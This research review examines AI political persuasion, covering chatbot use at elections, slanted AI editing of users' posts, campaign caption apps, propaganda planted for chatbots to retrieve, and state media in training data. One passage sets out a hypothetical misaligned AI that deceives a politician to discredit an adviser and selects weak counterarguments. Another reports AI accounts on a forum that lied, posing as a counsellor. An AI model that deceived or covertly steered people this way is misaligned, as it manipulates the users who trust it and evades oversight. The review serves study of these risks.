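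These shares rose sharply as the vote approached. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 per cent of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Many voters know little about the choices in these contests, so a chatbot's answer may have few other sources to compete with.

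Even if only a small share of conversations touch on politics, they can involve a large share of users. If someone has ten conversations a week, each with a 5.75 per cent chance of touching on politics, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9425^10, or about 45 per cent. The true share of users who discuss politics in a given week is probably lower, because political conversations cluster among people who follow politics closely. Velez and colleagues point out that these people are also the hardest to persuade.

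Figures from one company may not hold for others, and how people use AI is changing. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters increasingly turn to AI for information on elections.

### Do the laboratory effects carry over?

Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read what the chatbot writes, but most other people would rather do something else. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly forecasts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to bring about at scale.

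Attention is scarce, but campaigns can buy it. Simon himself cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. If that is right, the need to find an audience reduces AI's cost advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and claims that the laboratory effects do not translate into real-world persuasion at all. He argues that if they did, it would show in elections, and that the 2026 US midterms were a good test. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

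That is weak evidence about persuasion in conversation. An advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections, however it was made. An election result also has many causes, and the result alone cannot separate them. If AI had gained the Republicans a point, a larger shift towards the Democrats would have hidden it.

Tadepalli's *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) is more relevant. It describes campaigns that were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. In one campaign, it reports, only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 people for every 10,000 targeted. This is good evidence that campaigns can't easily start long conversations with strangers, but we can't infer much from it about chatbots that people open by themselves every day. Without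 a comparison to human texters, it also doesn't show whether voters were ignoring the AI or political texts in general.

He also points to covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report, none of the five operations attracted much engagement from real audiences, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. The accounts had no reputation or audience, so their failure fits the view that reach is the obstacle, but it doesn't show how much a trusted source could persuade people.

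One field test avoided this problem with attention. Linch reports that researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users did. They also lied, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. The test shows that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey, though it covered only people who had asked for counterarguments. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the wider world, and guesses that AI is overall more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional.

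How much a chatbot persuades people depends on the subject as well as the setting. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* summarizes experiments published in *Nature*. In one, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved people by about 10 points in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. The American effect was still about four times the average for traditional political advertisements in earlier elections. Because these experiments took place during real campaigns, they show that chatbots can persuade people even on questions they care about. However, the experiments guaranteed that each participant had the conversation.

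### Small advantages and constant advisers

Even a small effect could decide a close election. Suppose a chatbot tries to steer a million voters towards one candidate and shifts 1 per cent of them, the effect Velez and colleagues estimated for stealth persuasion on basic income. If all 10,000 would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the margin changes by 20,000 votes. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter, but their estimate is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points), and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues or in prominent elections.

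The evidence so far suggests that small effects don't build up in the same person over time. The weekly surveys in the field experiment showed no sign that opinions moved further as the weeks went by. But the experiment lasted only eight weeks, and most participants heard the argument only a few times or not at all.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that future systems won't have to look for opportunities to persuade people. It describes a hypothetical politician whose AI is trying to discredit a longtime adviser. The AI has given good advice for months, so the politician has reason to believe it. The chief of staff, who also uses AI, has noticed that the adviser seems absent. A think-tank report written with AI's help criticises the adviser's record, and when the politician asks for the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments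 available. The politician sees several sources that agree and has no easy way to discover that they all trace back to the same system.

If that happened, the bottleneck in the field experiment would largely disappear. Users would ask the AI about the subject on which it was trying to mislead them, and it would also select much of the other information they saw. The essay supports part of this with evidence that governments are adopting AI quickly. In January 2026, for example, the US Defense Secretary announced that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network.

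Adoption will give such systems access to powerful people, but those people won't necessarily believe them. The scenario also assumes that the AI is trying to deceive, that other systems don't expose it, and that there are no safeguards. Officials already depend on human experts with slanted priorities, and they manage this partly by consulting several of them. This would work less well if all the experts relied on the same AI.

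*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power would not need extraordinary persuasive skill. It reasons that dictators have taken over countries with human abilities, and that an AI could support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, which makes the successful dictators a poor guide to the odds. Its other evidence is that some people have become delusional after long involvement with chatbots. These cases show that an AI can have a very large effect on a few vulnerable people, but they don't show that it could predictably direct them or affect most users as strongly.

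Both essays depend on what happens when someone comes to rely on an AI over a long period. The field experiment provides only weak evidence about this. The stealth effect was 0.060 standard deviations among participants who trusted the chatbot before the persuasion began, compared with 0.021 among those who did not. That difference could easily be due to chance, and all the participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks.

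## Changing what users write to one another

An AI system can also shift opinion by editing what people write to one another. Suppose a woman drafts a post about gun control, clicks a button that offers to improve it and publishes the result. If the new version is slightly more favourable to gun control than her draft, her friends read a slightly different opinion from the one she holds, and it comes from someone they trust.

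### What happens to a post when a model improves it

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from five families on 13 contested topics. In one task, they gave the models real Twitter posts and asked them to improve the posts or make them more engaging or more polished. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years but has since withdrawn it. In the other task, the models turned one-sentence arguments from the web into posts. In both tasks, the researchers used the system prompt to instruct the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

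To measure slant, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic. Each converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares them with the averages for human texts in favour and against. Their combined score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the slant is the score after editing minus the score before. The researchers used similar numbers of posts from both sides where they could, so a model that only strengthened the opinion already in each post should show little overall slant.

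In one example, a user wrote that wanting to make the world better for everyone apparently made her ugly, and added the hashtag "#feminist". A Llama model rewrote this as a proud declaration that her advocacy for equality made her "unapologetically beautiful", which raised the score from 0.70 to 0.97.

All the models introduced slants, mostly in the same directions. Some edits reversed the writer's position. For example, a post that ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax came back with "#ClimateAction". The table shows how often this happened with a small open model from Google and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study. The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from the drafting task.

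| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

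Few people would knowingly publish a post that contradicts their own views, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left these reversals out of their main measurement. They still found a slant on nearly every topic.

The classifiers agreed with the human labels on only 82 per cent of the Twitter posts about feminism, so some of the apparent reversals may be errors. The researchers checked the measure by telling Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, and the slant moved in the expected direction each time. This suggests that the scores reflect real changes in slant, but it doesn't show that the size of the scores is accurate.

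Atheism is an odd case because the models produced favourable statements about it when asked directly, but their edits tended to push posts against it. When one user wrote that Jesus "wasn't real", Gemma returned a post about how his story continues to inspire. Across all topics, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the slant of its edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in slant. An auditor who only asked a model for its views would therefore miss most of the slant in its edits.

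Nobody has established why atheism differs. It may be because models asked to polish a post make it more cheerful, and cheerful posts on this topic are often religious. That could also explain why Gemma's edits made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which a simple left-wing or right-wing slant could not.

### From one edit to a shared opinion

A slant of a few points in one post matters little by itself. Tsirtsis and colleagues ask what happens when people read each other's edited posts, change their minds slightly and write new posts, which the tool edits again. They adapt the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of social influence that earlier researchers have tested on groups of people without AI.

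Each person starts with an initial opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, their new opinion is a weighted average:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited posts

The weight λ measures stubbornness, from 0 for someone who adopts the average of what they read to 1 for someone who never changes their mind. In the model, some neighbours can also count for more than others.

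The tool changes an opinion x into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the position towards which the tool pulls posts, and m is how much of the writer's own opinion survives. If m were 1, the tool would change nothing.

In an example population, everyone starts at 0.5 and uses the tool for every post, with ν = 0.7, m = 0.9 and λ = 0.2.

1. The tool turns a post at 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a shift of 0.02.
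2. Everyone reads posts at 0.52 and moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516.
3. They now write posts at 0.516, which the tool changes to about 0.534. After reading those, they move to about 0.528.
4. The steps get smaller each round, because initial opinions keep pulling people back. Opinion settles where x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07), which gives x ≈ 0.557.

The final shift is 0.057, almost three times the effect of a single edit. It grows because the tool keeps adding its slant to posts by people whom earlier edits have already moved. When everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the multiplier is

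(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

which here is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.9.

The size of the shift depends heavily on how stubborn people are. If λ were 0.6 instead of 0.2, opinion would settle at about 0.513, and the total shift would be smaller than that of one edit. If λ stayed at 0.2 but only half of each person's neighbours used the tool, opinion would still make more than half of the full shift, settling near 0.533.

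Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits. When 60 per cent of users adopted the tool, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one round of edits. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the tool favoured the minority. Nobody has yet observed this amplification on a platform. The simulation used real follower links, but the researchers generated the users' opinions and stubbornness at random and assumed a rule for how users influence each other.

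### Do people behave as the model assumes?

The model assumes that adopters publish whatever the tool returns and that readers take it at face value. It also assumes that people keep the same neighbours, never react against a post they dislike and receive no news from outside the network.

There is good evidence that people accept the edits. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 adults in the UK to write paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote a version from the participant's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI version only 23 per cent of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63 per cent of the time.

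Readers who did not know AI was involved rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. Most participants had said they did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme. They might check more carefully if their name or job were at stake, but the result suggests that letting people review the text is a weak safeguard.

In another experiment, with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more than paragraphs people wrote alone. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs that AI had changed most, and too small to detect for those it had changed least.

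These changes don't quite match the formula, though, because f(x) pulls everyone towards the same point, while an edit that makes everyone sound more extreme pushes the two sides apart. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a third pattern in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a model however they liked. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among those who had the model generate much of the text than among people writing without AI.

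The difference may come from what the writer gives the model. Röttger and colleagues always gave it the writer's opinion in some form, which it could state more forcefully. Someone who asks for an essay without taking a side may get a balanced one. The size of the effect among heavy users is also uncertain because the group was small. People who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without AI, which suggests that the distortion depends on how much of the writing people hand over to the model.

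AI models can change a writer's argument even when asked only to correct the grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues gave models essays that students had written about self-driving cars before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked only for grammar corrections, added that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages."

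The assumption of a fixed network may also be wrong. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes experiments in which 711 people chatted in small groups and could change groups after each three-minute round. Some of them received AI suggestions for their messages. According to the paper, these suggestions can make people less likely to sort themselves by opinion. A tool might therefore change who talks to whom as well as what they say, so its overall effect could differ from the simulated one.

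### Can a developer remove the slant?

Models can distort what people mean even when told not to. Tsirtsis and colleagues included such an instruction in every test and still found slants. Röttger and colleagues tried a more detailed instruction, which explained that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this. The distortion fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop that could be due to chance.

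Selecting among several drafts worked better. Röttger and colleagues trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and another to predict how extreme they would find the writer's own paragraph. The system then generated ten drafts and chose the one whose predicted extremeness was closest to that of the writer's paragraph. This cut the distortion by more than half, to 3.4 points.

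But writers also preferred the AI version to their own less often, in 48.8 per cent of cases instead of 58.9. The selected drafts did less to make them seem confident, clear and knowledgeable, which they had liked about the AI versions. A company that adopted this method could therefore lose users to a rival whose tool distorted more.

### When the assistant changes the writer's mind

In the opinion model, editing a post affects only its readers. Experiments suggest that it can also change the writer's opinion, in which case the model leaves out part of the effect. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) first showed this with 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed what participants wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

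*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two newer experiments by a team including Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell University. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. As they typed, some received AI suggestions in favour of the tests, about 24 words at a time, which they could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote alone.

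That effect is about as large as the effect of the single overt conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, although the topics and participants differ. About 30 per cent of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. Reading the same arguments in a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the result.

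In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The experiments measured opinions only shortly after writing, so the effect may fade, as it did after persuasive conversations.

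In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an account of how this happens. They showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions and asked what they had been thinking, then analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. Writers then spent their effort judging the suggested idea instead of looking for one of their own.

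Topics raised by the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything. This influence is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation, because the writers could inspect every suggestion but couldn't tell which ideas they would have had without it.

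Williams-Ceci's team told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither warning helped, Naaman told Scientific American. Röttger and colleagues also found that pop-up notices about distortion did not make writers detectably more likely to edit the AI text or prefer their own.

Results from conversations with chatbots are more mixed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that detailed labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), however, reports some protection. One of its warnings told people exactly which position the AI was instructed to promote.

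*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports the clearest success, with an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. Opinions moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points without the interface. Williams-Ceci has suggested that for writing assistants too, a notice attached to each slanted suggestion might work better than a general warning, but these experiments did not test such notices. Someone would also have to detect the slant before a notice could be attached.

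### Captions for supporters to post

Campaigns can also use AI to deliberately change what people write to one another. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes apps that give political supporters AI-written captions to post from their own accounts, a practice it calls "cyborg propaganda". An organiser enters an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill, and a model writes a different caption for each supporter, using their background and earlier posts to imitate their style. The software can then track reactions to the posts and adjust the next instruction.

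Organised posting is older than generative AI. The app Act.IL coordinated volunteers until 2022, and the company Greenfly advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message." Such campaigns used to have to choose between having thousands of people post the same words, which is easy to detect, and rewriting each message by hand. AI can now do most of that rewriting. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting on LogiVote, a platform that writes unique comments for users to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

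These apps also reduce the difficulty of getting people's attention, which limits persuasive chatbots. A campaign doesn't have to get strangers to talk to a chatbot if its supporters have friends who already read their posts. However, Kunst and colleagues rely largely on marketing material, leaked documents and journalism, which show what the software can do and who buys it, but not how many opinions it changes.

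Kunst and colleagues also consider the defence that the practice could let ordinary people pool their influence against wealthy or well-connected opponents. A supporter who agrees with a caption and chooses to post it is expressing a real opinion, like someone carrying a printed sign at a rally. But people at a rally can see that the signs match, while readers of the captions see what look like many independent judgements and may give them more weight than they would give one campaign's message. The posts can therefore mislead even if every account is genuine and every sentence is true.

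### Why European law largely misses this route

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that neither of the EU's two main laws on AI and online platforms directly addresses slanted editing. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their tests and disclose limitations, but it is unclear whether this includes testing for slant in edited text. Developers of the largest models must also reduce "systemic risks", a category that covers illegal, false or discriminatory content spread at scale, but not a post that AI editing has made slightly more favourable to gun control.

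The Act has stricter rules for systems intended to influence elections or voting. A button that improves posts has no such purpose, whatever its effects. The Act also requires labels on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to covering slanted editing, since it obliges platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think slanted editing could pose such a risk, but they doubt that courts would agree without better evidence that it changes opinions or votes. A platform can also introduce slant through its own instructions to a model, as they found when auditing X's "Explain this post" feature.

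Kunst and colleagues argue that caption apps escape regulation because current rules depend on telling people from bots, and a real citizen approves every post made with these apps. They propose regulating the companies that coordinate the posting as political committees. The public could then see who is behind a campaign, and the state would not have to judge what any individual supporter says.

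## Reaching the public through news, search and other publishers

People who have never used a chatbot still read AI-written text, because newspapers print it, search engines show it above their links and social platforms attach it to posts. A newspaper's editors can read an article before it appears, but a search engine generates its summary after someone types a question, so no employee sees it first. Similarly, X chooses the model and instructions behind its "Explain this post" button, but the user is the first person to read the result. AI agents with their own accounts can also post directly, without going through a publisher.

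### AI text in newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the news AI writes. The researchers ran 186,507 online articles, published by 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025, through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. Pangram classed about 5 per cent as AI-generated and another 4 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing. It seems to rarely misclassify human writing as AI text, since it flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone had access to ChatGPT. But it can't show what AI did in a mixed article, which could be anything from polishing sentences to supplying the argument.

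The share of articles using AI was highest for weather reports, at about 28 per cent, and much lower for conflict and war, at 4.3 per cent. Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7 per cent of articles, compared with 9.3 per cent at smaller newspapers. The average reader therefore probably sees less AI text than the overall figure of 9 per cent suggests.

Opinion pages are more worrying, because their purpose is to persuade. Russell and colleagues also examined 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The share that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for other articles in the same papers. Politicians, executives and other guest writers used AI far more than regular columnists, who hardly used it.

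AI text can also enter a newspaper through the people it quotes. Pangram classified one article in the Calexico Chronicle as human-written, but a quotation in it about a school grant looked AI-generated. The reporter probably received the quotation that way and may not have known.

### Answers above the links

Relatively few people use chatbots for news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the share who do so each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, and only 1 per cent call chatbots their main source. Press Gazette reports no increase in the UK or the US.

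Search summaries reach people who never chose to use AI, and Google's users cannot turn them off. Google withholds its summaries, called AI Overviews, from searches about breaking news, but it shows them for background questions about the same events.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots, summaries and ordinary links. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had recently spread. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one worded as if the story were true, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

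The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search. A search counted as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries failed more often than the links beneath them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories for which Bing produced a summary. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, which prevents the error only for questions that someone has already tested.

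Even a summary with the right conclusion can be hard to check. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, reported by NPR, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabrications.

Few people follow chatbots' citations, mainly because few people use chatbots for news. Across 27 countries and territories, 4 per cent of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they often or always click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19 per cent for search. Only about 9 per cent used chatbots for news, so the share among those users is roughly 45 per cent. Respondents may overstate how often they click through.

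These audits tested only the answers, so they can't show whether summaries change readers' opinions. The closest evidence is the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' opinions slightly more than unassisted ones. A search summary may have less effect because it usually doesn't argue for a position, or more because readers take it as neutral.

Influence through news may also be indirect. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, recalls the argument made by the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s that the media affect most people through "opinion leaders", who follow the news and discuss it with their friends and families. Chatbots may be reaching these people first. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 18 per cent of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7 per cent of people who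 get news once a day. If these intensive consumers repeat what they read, chatbots' answers would reach more people than use chatbots themselves.

### Material planted for chatbots to find

Publishers also influence AI systems. A chatbot with web search retrieves pages related to the question and writes its answer from them, so anyone who can get a page retrieved can affect the answer. Advertisers and governments both have an interest in doing this.

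The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filtered Russian propaganda out of its training data. The network apparently aimed to flood AI training data, a tactic known as "LLM grooming", rather than to attract human readers.

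In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 per cent and were inconclusive in the rest.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes the alarm this caused. Its researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to four chatbots from the UK and Switzerland, repeating each prompt to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent linked to a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Almost all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions, such as those about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. The paper attributes the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. It also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure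 prompts and for counting some answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

The two explanations are compatible, since claims are easiest to plant in a data void. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of AI models on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites had promoted and mainstream news had ignored. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI it had not. Mistral answered it eight times, and its replies ranged from "there is no evidence" to a plain yes.

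Larger audits have found lower rates. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions.

| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
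|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False stories from the Pravda network | 33.5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Kremlin claims, from widely debunked to obscure | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Narratives the Kremlin was promoting | Under 10% |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | Subjects that mainstream news had not covered | About 70% |

Much of the variation in these figures comes from which questions were asked and what counted as repeating a claim. GDI's figure includes answers that named the Russian source and added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28 per cent, or about 34 and 20 per cent of all their answers on these subjects.

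The sources a chatbot cites also depend on how the user words the question. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine, and in 24 per cent when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network. Planted material therefore seems to have little effect on answers to ordinary questions, but someone who asks about an obscure event may find only planted material.

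A developer could block its chatbot from reading known propaganda sites. GDI tried this with a list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34), although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *SWARM*. Trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages for the study, which found that a blocklist missed most of the results supporting Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carry it too. Maristany de las Casas describes ChatGPT citing an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. The article appeared beside verified sources as though it were one of them.

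### State media in training data

Publishers can also influence a model through its training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Chinese state media does this. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and another 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They looked for long passages matching these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset for training models.

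About 1.64 per cent of the documents matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the material in place.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a small open model, on the scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of these articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on unscripted articles from state-controlled media or on ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects.

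Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. People who didn't know which answer was which judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

A similar pattern appeared across 37 countries whose languages are largely exclusive to them. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to favour the government more in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and the researchers accept that each of their results has other possible explanations. Solomon Messing, one of the team, later repeated the main audits on current models and found that the pattern persisted, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government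 answers.

The balance of sources in training data also depends on which publishers allow their pages to be collected. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in web data used for training. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. In English, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 per cent of these articles in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025.

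State media made up only 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025. Within this total, the reported shares imply that controlled outlets grew from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all pages, while independent ones fell from 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. The recent change came mostly from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. They had good reasons to protect their work, but models may learn less from them as a result. State media make up a larger share in some smaller languages, including 17.8 per cent of all web pages in Uyghur.

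Li and colleagues also gave four older models state-media articles to consult on 251 disputed territories. The models' answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media they had retrieved.

### From published text to the next model

A slant could pass from one model to the next if publishers print AI-written text and developers train new models on it. There is evidence for the separate steps. Russell and colleagues found AI text in newspapers, and the Llama experiment showed that a few thousand slanted articles can change a model's answers, though those articles were government propaganda, not AI-written news. It is still conjecture that a slant that a commercial model introduces into the news survives a developer's filtering, enters a later model and grows.

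A simple calculation suggests when this feedback loop would matter. Suppose each new model has the average slant of its training text plus one unit of its own. If the previous model wrote 9 per cent of that text and the rest is neutral, the second model has a slant of 1.09 and later ones settle at about 1.10, only a tenth more than the original. If the previous model wrote half the text, the slant would settle at 2, twice the original. The loop is therefore a greater danger for subjects on which people write little, because models may write a larger share of the text.

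A company can also build the loop on purpose. Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, writes in the Taipei Times that Elon Musk launched the online encyclopedia Grokipedia in October 2025 to provide training data for Grok. Grok generates Grokipedia's articles, so it would be learning from its own output. Faddoul does not show how much this has changed Grok's answers.

A growing volume of AI text does not prove that opinions have changed. Mihăilescu points out in *The 'Dead Internet Theory' and the rise of synthetic politics* that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign caused no measurable change in attitudes or voting among the people exposed to it.

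### Do editors remove the slant?

Newsrooms can defend AI drafts by saying that an editor checks them. To see how well such checks work, Russell and colleagues manually checked 100 published articles that the AI detector Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human. They found invented or incorrect claims, such as fabricated quotations and wrong statistics, in 41 per cent of the AI articles and 5 per cent of the human ones.

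Any review those articles received did not remove these errors. But the comparison doesn't show how many other errors editors caught, and local newspapers that rely on AI often have few staff, which could itself lead to mistakes.

Slant is harder to catch than a false quotation, which an editor can check by phoning the person quoted. An editor who reads the original interview can notice that a summary has turned it from neutral to negative, but a slight drift towards the political centre would show up only if the newsroom compared many drafts with their originals. Editors may also accept too much, as most writers did when Röttger and colleagues gave them AI versions of their own opinions. An editor may know less than those writers did about what the text should say.

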